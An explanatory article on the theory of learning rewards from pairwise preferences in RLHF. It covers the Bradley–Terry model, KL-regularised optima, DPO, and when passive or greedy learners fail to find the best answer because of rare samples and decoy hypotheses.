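# Whether learning rewards from pairwise preferences alone yields optimal policies

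## Learning a reward from comparisons, and three meanings of success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its output. People pick the better of two outputs. The method uses many such choices to estimate a reward, a number for how good each output is, and then trains the system to produce outputs with a high reward. Developers use RLHF mostly for language models, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer.

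This kind of training can improve a system a great deal and still leave it well short of the best behaviour its judges would have approved of, for instance because they never saw that behaviour. Some researchers therefore want the system to seek out unfamiliar outputs deliberately, while others argue that it doesn't need to. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how the training works and what each side counts as success.

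### Origins and present use

Learning a reward from comparisons builds on a statistical model for ranking items from paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the procedure its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained neural networks to play video games and move simulated robots from people's choices between short clips. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, training it to continue passages of text and summarise articles. They asked for choices because people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and comparisons proved almost as useful in synthetic tests.

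Developers still use comparisons to train large models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data used in post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. More detail is available for two open recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses. Both start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, go on to direct preference optimization (a method explained below), and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The preferences don't always come from people. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, picked the winner and the loser for 125,000 of OLMo 3's comparison pairs. Comparisons are also one of several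 ingredients in training, whereas the theory is about what they can achieve by themselves.

### The training loop

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of it for comparison.

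1. Take a prompt and draw two answers to it, in the simplest version both from the current policy.
2. Show the pair to a judge and record which answer the judge prefers.
3. Fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. Adjust the policy so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a charge for moving far from the reference policy.
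5. Go back to the first step with the adjusted policy.

Many projects run this cycle only once, using comparisons between answers from the reference policy or another model. This is offline learning, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas online learning keeps collecting them as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues tried both and explained that online learning might help because a reward model trained only on the old policy's answers may score the new policy's answers inaccurately. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle about once a week, each time deploying the latest model to crowdworkers.

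### From choices to rewards

Fitting a reward requires an assumption about how judges choose, and most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each answer a has a true reward r(a). The judge then prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

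The formula also follows from discrete choice theory, which economists use to model decisions such as whether to travel by bus or car. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation, which assumes that at each comparison the judge perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the probability of preferring a is exactly the one given by the formula above. Judges in this model make mistakes, but they are always more likely to pick the better answer, and mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows.

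Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose three answers to one prompt have rewards 0, 1 and 2. The second beats the first 73% of the time, the third beats the second 73% of the time, and the third beats the first 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences and the percentages unchanged, so no number of comparisons could distinguish rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from rewards of 100, 101 and 102. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the unknown constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since judges only compare answers to the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one answer removes the ambiguity. This ambiguity matters little for training, because adding a constant raises every policy's average reward equally and does not change which policy is best.

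The fit itself is maximum likelihood: choose the scores that maximise

the sum, over all recorded choices, of log P(winner beats loser).

With a single pair, this can be done by hand. If the second answer wins 73 of 100 comparisons with the first, the best-fitting difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99, close to the true value of 1. With more answers, the model also predicts preferences between pairs that nobody compared. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. Real judges may not follow this prediction, and no reward can fit some patterns of preference.

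The reward is harder to learn for an answer that appears in no comparison. If the reward model keeps a separate score for each answer, any score for the missing answer fits the data equally well. A neural network will extrapolate a score from answers that look similar, but that score may be far off.

### The charge for moving away

A policy that only maximised the fitted reward would always give the top-scoring answer, even where the score was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, to keep the policy where the reward model was reliable. The penalty also kept the text coherent in their style tasks, where the judges rated only style. Xiong and colleagues argue that even an exact reward would not remove the need for the penalty, because a policy that only maximises a safety reward tends to avoid answering at all.

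The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a single prompt, KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the answers that the new policy π produces, where π_ref is the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that always gives one answer, to which the reference gives probability 1%, pays log(100), about 4.6. If the reference never gives that answer, the charge is infinite. The objective is then

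J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving. Notation varies here in a way that can trip up a reader who goes from paper to paper. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write η for 1/β, while Xiong and colleagues write η for β itself.

The policy with the highest value of J has a simple form:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

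Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives

r(a) = β · log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β · log Z.

Put the right-hand side in place of the reward in J. The terms with π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

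The first term is the same for every policy. KL is never negative and is zero only when its two policies coincide, so only π* maximises the objective. Any other policy scores lower than π* by exactly β times its divergence from π*. When r is the true reward, π* is the regularised optimum. When r is a fitted reward, the same formula gives the policy that the training step is meant to produce.

Suppose the reference policy gives the first of the three answers 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. The table shows the regularised optimum for four values of β.

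| β | Chance of giving the third answer | Average true reward | Wins against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.16 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.73 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 1.92 | 86% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 88% |

At any positive β, the optimal policy remains random and gives some probability to every answer the reference policy sometimes gives. It gives zero probability to any answer the reference policy never gives, however high the reward.

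### Direct preference optimization

The rearranged formula for r(a) expresses a reward in terms of a policy, and Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on it. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. In that difference the term β · log Z appears twice with opposite signs and disappears, which leaves

r(a) − r(b) = β · log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β · log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)).

So the probability that a judge prefers a to b depends only on how much π* has raised or lowered each answer's probability relative to the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data, preference model and likelihood are the same as before, but DPO adjusts the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate table of scores.

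The three-answer example confirms this. At β = 1, the regularised optimum raises the probability of the third answer from 1% to 6.8% and lowers that of the first from 98% to 90.7%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.92 and −0.08, and their difference is 2, which is the true difference in reward.

DPO requires neither a separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning of step 4. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent, up to a constant for each prompt, to one that some policy expresses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats learning the regularised optimum and learning the true preference probabilities as the same task. These results describe an ideal fit, but a real network may be unable to represent the right policy,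 and finite data may not single it out.

DPO was originally an offline method. Its online version draws new pairs from the policy after each update and has a judge label them.

### Beating the reference, and being best

The easiest standard to check is whether the new policy beats the reference policy. Judges compare answers from the two, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the new policy wins. Ziegler and colleagues tracked progress this way during training. Rafailov and colleagues could measure reward itself in one experiment, where an automatic classifier of film reviews supplied the true reward. For summaries and dialogue they had no true reward, so they used win rates against fixed answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhang and Ranganath gave a theoretical reason for using win rates, proving that any evaluation that respects both the judges' preferences and how often each answer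 occurs must be a form of win rate.

A policy with a high win rate can still fall far short of the best achievable result. Suppose the reference policy always gives the first of the three answers. A policy that always gives the second wins 73% of its comparisons, which most developers would regard as a clear success, but it earns only half the available reward. Win rate also rises more slowly at high rewards. An answer with reward 5 would beat the reference 99.3% of the time, and one with reward 10 would beat it 99.995% of the time, so doubling the reward adds less than one percentage point.

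Win rate can even rank policies in a different order from average reward. A policy that gives the third answer 55% of the time and the first answer otherwise has an average reward of 1.1, compared with 1.0 for always giving the second. Yet it wins less often against the reference, in 71% of comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath showed that under Bradley–Terry the same policy is best by both measures, though the measures can rank the other policies differently.

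Most theorems use a second standard, closeness to the regularised optimum, measured by the suboptimality gap J(π*) − J(π). This optimum depends on β and the reference policy, and may differ very little from the reference policy. In the top row of the table, where β is 1, the regularised optimum still gives the first answer 91% of the time and wins 53% of its comparisons against the reference policy. A policy that always gave the second answer would win 72% and get six times the reward. But its value on the regularised objective would be 1 − 4.6 = −3.6, compared with 0.08 for the optimum, entirely because of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

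The third standard is the highest true reward, with no penalty. In the example, only the policy that always gives the third answer meets it. The second and third standards converge as β shrinks. A policy that always gives the best answer incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability for that answer. The regularised optimum has at least as high a value of J, and its average true reward is never below its J, so that reward is at most β · log(1/p) short of the maximum. This bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 if β is about 0.02 when p is 1%, or about 0.007 when p is one in a million. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) focuses on small values of β partly so that the policy can depart far enough from the reference to give new answers.

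### Measuring the learner and its data

The suboptimality gap describes one policy. An online learner goes through a series of policies, and its regret is the sum of their gaps over all rounds. If a learner settled on the second answer for 1,000 rounds, its regret in true reward would be 1,000. If its gap instead shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total after 1,000 rounds would be about 7.5. Because regret includes the poor answers given along the way, a learner that deliberately tries bad answers early can have high regret even if its final policy has a very small gap. Regret also depends on which policy's answers are counted. In the online method of Xiong and colleagues, a second policy exists only to make the comparisons more informative, and its poor answers don't add to the regret.

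Coverage is how well the samples from one policy include the answers that another policy would give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the largest ratio, over all answers, of the target policy's probability to the sampling policy's. If the sampling policy gives the third answer 1% of the time and the target policy always gives it, the ratio is 100, and the answer turns up about once in 100 draws. A ratio near 1 means good coverage, and the ratio is infinite if the sampling policy never gives that answer. The paper distinguishes a strict version, in which the samples must cover every possible policy, from a weaker one, in which they must cover only policies within a certain KL of the reference. Kim and colleagues use a measure based on features that answers share. By that measure, samples can cover an answer they do not contain if they vary enough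 in the features that determine its reward.

The learner can choose where its samples come from. With passive sampling, it collects comparisons on whatever the current policy produces, without seeking novelty. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, and the learner does explore somewhat, since the policy is random and occasionally produces unlikely answers. Deliberate exploration means choosing answers or pairs because their value is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues did this by fitting several reward models and asking the judge about pairs on which the models disagreed. Another method is to add an exploration bonus, a term in the training objective that favours options that could still turn out to be good. A passive learner tries the third answer only if the policy happens to produce it, whereas a learner that explores deliberately tries it because the comparisons so far leave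 its reward uncertain.

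## A better answer that is almost never sampled

Xie and colleagues proved that passive sampling can delay learning for a very long time, even when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the learner collects new comparisons after every update. Their example has only one prompt and two answers.

### The two answers

The better answer, a, has reward 1, and the worse answer, b, has reward 1/2. The reference policy gives a with probability

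ε = exp(−c/β),

where c is a positive constant no larger than 1/8. The numbers below use c = 1/8 unless they state another value. With β = 0.02, ε is about 0.0019, so the reference policy gives the better answer about once in 518 attempts.

The regularised optimum gives it almost every time. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), so its odds of giving a rather than b are

ε/(1 − ε) · exp(1/(2β)).

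The first factor is about exp(−1/(8β)), which makes the product roughly exp(3/(8β)). At β = 0.02 the odds are about 139 million to one.

A policy that always gives answer a gets a reward of 1 and incurs a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε) = c = 0.125, so the optimum is worth about 0.875. The reference policy incurs no penalty and gets a reward of 0.5 + ε/2, or about 0.501. A learner that stays at the reference policy has a suboptimality gap of about 0.374, which approaches 0.375 as β shrinks. The published proof uses cruder bounds and guarantees a gap of at least 1/8.

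### Why the learner stays put

The learner runs online DPO, starting from the reference policy. In each round, it draws two answers independently from the current policy, sees which one is chosen, and refits to all the choices so far.

In the first round both answers are b with probability (1 − ε)², which is 99.6% at β = 0.02. The judge then compares b with itself, so the result is a coin toss. Every policy predicts 50% for such a pair, because the two log-ratios in the DPO formula cancel. After T such rounds, every policy has the same log-likelihood, T · log(1/2), so the fit may return the reference policy again. If it does, both answers in the second round are b with the same probability as in the first.

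The chance that this continues for T rounds is (1 − ε)^(2T). For T = 1/(2ε) it is (1 − ε)^(1/ε), which is close to 1/e, or 37%, when ε is small. Xie and colleagues gave 1/e as a lower bound in the first version of their paper, but the true value is always slightly below 1/e. In the published version they proved a bound of 1/4 instead. Their Proposition 2.1 states that for every β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy the learner produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a gap of at least 1/8.

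| β | Reference policy's chance of giving a | Rounds, 1/(2ε) | Gap at the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 | 0.334 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 | 0.374 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | 134,000 | 0.375 |
| 0.005 | about 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion | 0.375 |

Collecting the comparisons online does not help here. As long as the policy equals the reference policy, its new samples have the same distribution as a fixed set of samples from the reference policy, so the proof also covers offline DPO. Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the common finding that offline DPO does worse because it lacks samples from the current policy, since their learner has those samples and still fails.

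Replacing DPO with a separate reward model would not help either, since the data would not determine the score of answer *a*. This problem is known in the statistics of ranking. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) rules it out by assuming that a chain of comparisons links every pair of items.

### Why the wait is exponential in 1/β

For a fixed reference policy, β does not affect how long the better answer takes to appear. If ε is 0.0019, the first comparison between a and b takes about 260 rounds on average, whether β is 0.02 or 0.002.

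β determines which rare answers belong in the optimum. Adopting answer a adds 1/2 to the reward, which outweighs the KL penalty as long as the reference policy's probability of giving a, ε, is larger than about exp(−1/(2β)). A smaller β therefore makes the optimum harder to learn, because the optimum can then consist almost entirely of an answer that the reference policy hardly ever gives. The proposition uses a reference policy that makes a as rare as possible while keeping the gap comfortably large. The exponential delay is a worst case over reference policies, and a reference policy that gives a 10% of the time causes no comparable delay at any β.

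Choosing c = 1/8 is also conservative. With c = 1/4, the gap at the reference policy is still about 0.25, but the number of rounds at β = 0.02 rises from 259 to 134,000.

Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1 in the experiments in the first version of their paper. This is outside the range of the proposition, and the formula would give fewer than two rounds. But β only has meaning relative to the size of the rewards. If the rewards were 10 and 5 instead of 1 and 1/2, a learner with β = 0.1 would have the same policies and the same wait as the learner with β = 0.01 in the table. A particular excellent reply from a language model can also have a probability far below one in a million, although many different replies may be about equally good. The severity of the problem in practice depends on the total probability of all the good replies, which cannot be determined from the example.

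The result is compatible with the positive theorems for greedy learners, which a later section explains. For example, the regret bound of Wu and colleagues contains a factor of exp(1/β), about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02.

### Ties and the choice of policies

The proof disadvantages the learner by restricting it to two policies, the reference policy and the regularised optimum, and by breaking ties in favour of the reference policy.

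Ordinary training behaves in the same way as the tie-breaking rule, even though the rule may look contrived. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the gradient of the DPO objective, which is the direction in which training adjusts the policy. One part raises the probability of the winner and the other lowers that of the loser. If the winner and loser are the same answer, the two parts cancel, so gradient descent that starts at the reference policy stays there. They also state a general theorem that a step of gradient descent leaves the probability of a high-reward answer unchanged if that answer is absent from the data. In a neural network, training on other pairs could shift an unseen answer's probability, but the theorem holds exactly in the two-answer example because b is the only other answer, so every pair compares b with itself.

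If the learner broke ties between policies by tossing a coin, it would no longer be guaranteed to fail. It would pick the optimal policy about half the time from the second round onwards. But that policy would almost always draw a twice, and comparing a with itself is as uninformative as comparing b with itself, so the next round would be another coin toss.

If a is better, a rule that always picked the other policy would reach the optimum after one round and gain 0.375. But it would also pick that policy if both answers had reward 1/2, since the comparisons would look identical. The reference policy would then be the best one, and the rule would lose 0.125 by leaving it. Xie and colleagues deliberately take this kind of gamble with their exploration bonus, which a later section covers.

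When more policies are allowed, more of them fit the data equally well. Before any comparison between a and b, this is true of every policy on the two answers, including one that always gives a and one that never does. Song and colleagues use this in their own counterexamples, where DPO puts weight on answers that the data don't cover and has no performance guarantee. Without coverage, a learner might keep its current policy or switch to an untested answer, depending on details of the fitting procedure.

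A more practical objection is that no developer would pay people to compare an answer with itself. If the learner discarded identical pairs instead of showing them to the judge, it would need just as many samples but very few human judgments. Since samples are cheap compared with judgments, this would remove most of the cost.

The published version closes this loophole with a second example, Proposition E.1, in which one of K answers has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Suppose K = 518 and the reference policy gives each answer equally often. Most pairs now contain two different answers, so the judge has to look at them, but in nearly all of them both answers have reward 0. The learner again chooses between the reference policy and the optimum, which differ only in how they treat the best answer. Both predict 50% for every pair that lacks the best answer, so those comparisons cannot distinguish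 them. Over K/2 rounds, here 259, there is at least a one in four chance that the learner never samples the best answer. That answer is rare only because there are so many alternatives, not because the reference policy is biased against it.

Xie and colleagues state this result for any reference policy, with the reward of 1 on the answer that policy gives least often. Their proof uses a penalty of β · log K for moving to this answer, which is correct when its probability under the reference policy is about 1/K. If the reference policy gave the answer far less often, the penalty could cancel the gain, and if it never gave the answer, no gap would remain. This problem does not affect the case where the reference policy is uniform.

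### When the better answer turns up

In the two-answer example, the learner eventually compares a with b. The probability of this comparison in any given round is 2ε(1 − ε). At β = 0.02, the first one takes 260 rounds on average, and there is about a 2% chance that it still hasn't happened after 1,000 rounds.

After that, learning takes few comparisons. The judge prefers a to b 62% of the time, as the optimum predicts, while the reference policy predicts 50%. If a wins the first comparison, the optimum fits the data better and the learner switches to it immediately. The learner then gives a almost every time, and the gap is zero. If b wins, the reference policy fits better for now, and the learner waits for another informative pair. It switches once a has won more than about 56% of its comparisons with b, which takes about six comparisons on average, regardless of β.

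A passive learner therefore spends most of its rounds waiting for an informative comparison. At β = 0.02, it needs around 1,500 rounds to get six of them, while a learner that asked the judge to compare a and b every time would need about six rounds. At β = 0.01, the passive learner would need roughly 800,000 rounds, and the other learner would still need about six.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, ran a simulation that shows how quickly passive sampling can work when no answer is rare. The reference policy gave six answers equally often, and the true reward depended on 25 unknown numbers shared by all the answers. Kang ran 50 trials at each of three settings, with β equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In all of them, the fitted reward ranked the best answer first for nearly every prompt well before the hundredth comparison, without an exploration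 bonus. The conditions were favourable, since Kang selected a problem in which the best answer always led by at least 0.27 and comparing any two answers also gave information about the others.

The two-policy restriction limits the harm from an unlucky comparison, which can do no worse than send the learner back to the reference policy. A learner free to choose any policy can move too far after one comparison. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957 for ranking teams. The estimates all exist only if the teams cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game against the other. After a single comparison between a and b, one answer has won every time, so the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite. If a won, the fitted policy always gives a, which is very close to the optimum. But b wins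 38% of the time, and the fitted policy then never gives a.

Limiting the rewards to values between 0 and 1 prevents this permanent failure, because the KL penalty then keeps the probability of a above zero. Kang shows this for bounded rewards in general. The probability can still become extremely small. If b wins the first comparison at β = 0.02, the best-fitting rewards put b 1 point above a, and the probability of a falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. A passive learner would eventually draw a again, but not within any feasible amount of training.

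*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) reports a simulation in which something similar may have happened. There were 1,000 possible answers, and the reference policy rarely sampled the best one. A passive DPO learner trained for 5,000 rounds of 32 pairs each, or 160,000 comparisons. It settled on an inferior answer and never sampled the best one, whereas three versions with an exploration bonus found it. Unlike the learner in the two-answer proof, this one changed its policy. As it put more probability on the inferior answer, it left less for all the others, including the best one. However, 5,000 rounds cannot show that the failure was permanent, and a policy that keeps every probability above zero would find the best answer if training went on long enough.

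## A learner that only ever tries its current favourite

Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the policy random, so a greedy learner always gives the answer it currently scores highest, then updates its scores. In the two-answer example the better answer was slow to appear, but this learner can reach a point where it never gives a particular answer again.

Theorists study such learners in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees a noisy reward for that option only. In the standard example of failure, each option pays 1 or 0 and the learner starts by trying each option once. Suppose the best option pays 0 on its first trial and another pays 1. The best option's average is then 0, and the other's can fall but never reaches 0, so a greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest average, never tries the best option again.

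Extra trials at the start reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the best option gives a reward half the time, the chance that it fails ten trials in a row is under 0.1%, but the learner can abandon it for looking only slightly worse than its rival. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that after N initial trials of each of two options, the probability that the greedy learner never tries the better one again is at least of order 1/√N, as long as their average rewards differ by less than about 1/√N. For two options that close, a hundred times as many initial trials lowers this bound only tenfold.

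### Decoys

In that setting the learner finds out nothing about one option by trying the other, whereas a reward model can generalise from one answer to another. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy learning succeeds if the learner knows how rewards are related. Their learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, f*. In each round it picks the candidate with the best least-squares fit to all the rewards so far, then gives the answer with the highest reward under that candidate.

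A decoy is a wrong candidate whose favourite is not truly the best answer, but which predicts that favourite's value correctly. If a_dec is the decoy's favourite and a* is the best answer, then

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*).

A learner that adopts the decoy gives the answer a_dec and receives, on average, exactly the reward it expected, so it never sees evidence against the decoy. A problem is self-identifiable if it has no decoy or, equivalently, if knowing the exact value of any inferior answer is enough to show that it is inferior.

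Slivkins and colleagues give an example with two answers and two candidates. One candidate values the answers at 2 and 1, the other at 0.5 and 1. If the true values are 2 and 1, the other candidate is a decoy, because its favourite is the second answer, which it correctly values at 1. Suppose the learner starts by trying each answer once, with noise of variance 1. It adopts the decoy if the first answer's reward is below 1.25, halfway between 2 and 0.5, which happens 23% of the time. It then gives the second answer forever, since both candidates predict 1 for that answer and no further reward can separate them.

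If the true values are instead 0.5 and 1, the learner starts with the wrong candidate just as often, but the mistake now makes it give the first answer. That answer's average falls towards 0.5, and the learner switches to the right candidate. A greedy learner can therefore discover that an answer is overrated by trying it, but has no such way to discover that an answer is underrated.

### The theorem

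In the theorem, greedy learning succeeds if expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks to zero, and fails if expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. T₀ is the number of initial trials, and Γ(f) is the smallest non-zero difference between f's value and another candidate's value for the same answer.

If the problem is self-identifiable, expected regret after t rounds is at most

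T₀ + (K/Γ(f*))² · O(log t),

whatever the initial trials were. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one trial of each answer, then with some positive probability it gives the decoy's favourite in every later round. That probability is at least exp(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)), and each such round costs the difference between the best answer and the decoy's favourite.

The proof that the learner succeeds starts with one inferior answer. Once the learner has given that answer often enough, its average observed reward is within Γ/2 of its true value. Any candidate that assigns it a different value then fits the data badly, so the best-fitting candidate must assign it the correct value. Because there is no decoy, every candidate that does so rates some other answer higher, and the learner stops giving the inferior one. This takes about K/Γ² · log t rounds for each inferior answer.

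The proof that the learner can fail relies on two independent events, each with positive probability. The initial trials of the other answers give rewards close to the decoy's predictions, and the average reward of the decoy's favourite always stays close to its true value. When both happen, the decoy is the best-fitting candidate in every round, and the learner never gathers the data that would show the decoy is wrong.

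The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure can be extremely small. With ten answers and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, and the bound is e raised to a negative multiple of 1,000. The real probability may be far higher, as in the two-candidate example, where it is 23%. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but its constants can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Linear and similarity-based rewards

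Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every problem of several standard types, including linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each answer has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. This structure usually does not protect a greedy learner, even though d well-chosen trials would reveal every weight.

Take two features, each equal to +1 or −1, with true weights 0.8 and 0.2. The best answer is (1, 1), with reward 1, while (1, −1) has reward 0.6. Weights of 0.3 and −0.3 are a decoy, because they make (1, −1) the favourite and correctly predict 0.6 for it, but wrongly predict 0 for (1, 1). A learner that always gives (1, −1) learns only the difference between the two weights, which is 0.6 for both the true weights and the decoy, so it cannot tell the two apart. The general proof uses the same construction, flipping the best answer's sign on the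 feature that matters least. It covers all but a small share of the weights on a fine grid, excluding cases such as those where all the weights are close to zero.

Lipschitz bandits assume only that the rewards of two answers never differ by more than the distance between the answers. For any inferior answer with a positive reward, there is a decoy in which that answer has the highest reward. In this decoy, the answer keeps its true reward, and the rewards of other answers fall with distance from it as fast as the assumption allows, until they reach zero. The published proof has a minimum where this construction needs a maximum, but the argument is sound. Similar constructions give decoys for almost all problems in which the reward is a quadratic or higher-degree polynomial function of a single number.

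The full characterisation applies to finite lists of candidates, so these examples round rewards or weights to a grid. A partial version allows infinitely many candidates. To establish failure, it requires that small changes to the decoy's values still give a possible reward function. To establish success, it requires that knowing an inferior answer's approximate value is enough to rule that answer out. Some problems satisfy neither condition.

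### Varied prompts

Greedy learning does much better when the situation changes from round to round. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, before it chooses. Suppose the learner that was stuck on (1, −1) sees some prompts for which the same choice has features (0.9, −1). The reward for those prompts is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 before. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 lowered the reward by 0.08, so the first weight must be 0.8 and the second 0.2. The learner now knows that (1, 1) has a reward of 1 without having tried it.

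Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version for linear rewards. It requires the features of each available choice to vary in every direction, independently of the other choices' features. The learner's choices then reveal all the weights, whatever policy it follows, so no decoy can exist. Even very small variations are enough for eventual success, although they can make learning slow.

The variation has to include the right features. The same paper constructs problems in which only one choice has a certain feature, and that feature's weight makes it the best choice. A decoy gives the feature a large negative weight, so the learner avoids the only choice that could correct the mistake, however much the other features vary.

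Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, earlier proved a stronger result about learning speed for two choices with separate weights. They assume that, whatever the current estimates are, each choice looks best in a sufficiently diverse set of contexts. The greedy learner then keeps trying both, and its regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate. The assumption rules out any feature that is the same in every context, so a choice cannot have a separate bonus for being better in general. A learner that underestimated such a bonus badly enough would never make that choice.

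With enough diversity, greedy learning can also be close to the best available method. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that greedy learning almost matches the best regret rate of any algorithm on the same problem, averaged over the learner's prior beliefs. Bastani and colleagues also cite an empirical study in which greedy learning had lower regret than a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

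Language models receive extremely varied prompts, which is encouraging, but varied contexts are not enough in Lipschitz problems, where decoys remain for almost all reward functions. To succeed, the learner seems to need both varied contexts and a reward formula with a limited number of shared weights, so that experience with one answer determines the value of very different ones. The theorem does not settle whether a neural network's reward model generalises that reliably, so this has to be tested empirically.

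*When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) extends the idea of a decoy to tasks with several steps. In these tasks, a decoy is an alternative environment where the current policy would produce exactly the same experience but would be the best policy. The paper also describes a problem in which greedy learning succeeds even though one policy's experience does not vary in every direction. Missing information can trap the learner only if it matters for choosing between actions.

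### Easy problems

Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy learning succeeds only on problems where any reasonable method would. Here a reasonable method is one that stops giving an answer once the data have established, with high confidence, both the answer's value and that it is inferior. This requirement is weak, and an algorithm can meet it whether it explores a great deal or not at all. When no decoy exists, every such algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

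This concerns eventual success, not speed. Greedy learning can still be preferable on an easy problem because it uses no rounds on deliberate experiments. It can also do well on a problem that counts as a failure under the theorem. A learner stuck forever on an answer 0.001 below the best has regret proportional to the number of rounds, but few users would notice. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports simulations with many nearly optimal options, in which greedy learning quickly settled on one of them while UCB, a standard exploring algorithm, was still in its initial exploration phase. Language models may often have many nearly optimal options too.

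UCB explores through optimism. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each option's average and picks the highest total, so a rarely tried option gets another chance. For two options with a fixed difference in reward, its regret grows only logarithmically, with or without decoys. Banihashem and colleagues proved that any fixed amount of optimism leaves a positive probability of lock-in, and that the allowance must grow with the number of rounds to remove it. Only some choices need to be optimistic. If one in ten is, the exploration term in their regret bound rises about tenfold and the rest stays the same.

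Trial and error by users is a poor substitute for deliberate exploration by the learner. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make several attempts at a task, such as prompting an AI repeatedly and keeping the best result. Each person sees all earlier results and experiments only for personal benefit. For any fixed number of attempts per person, the group can still permanently stop choosing the better option, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of people.

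### Comparisons in place of rewards

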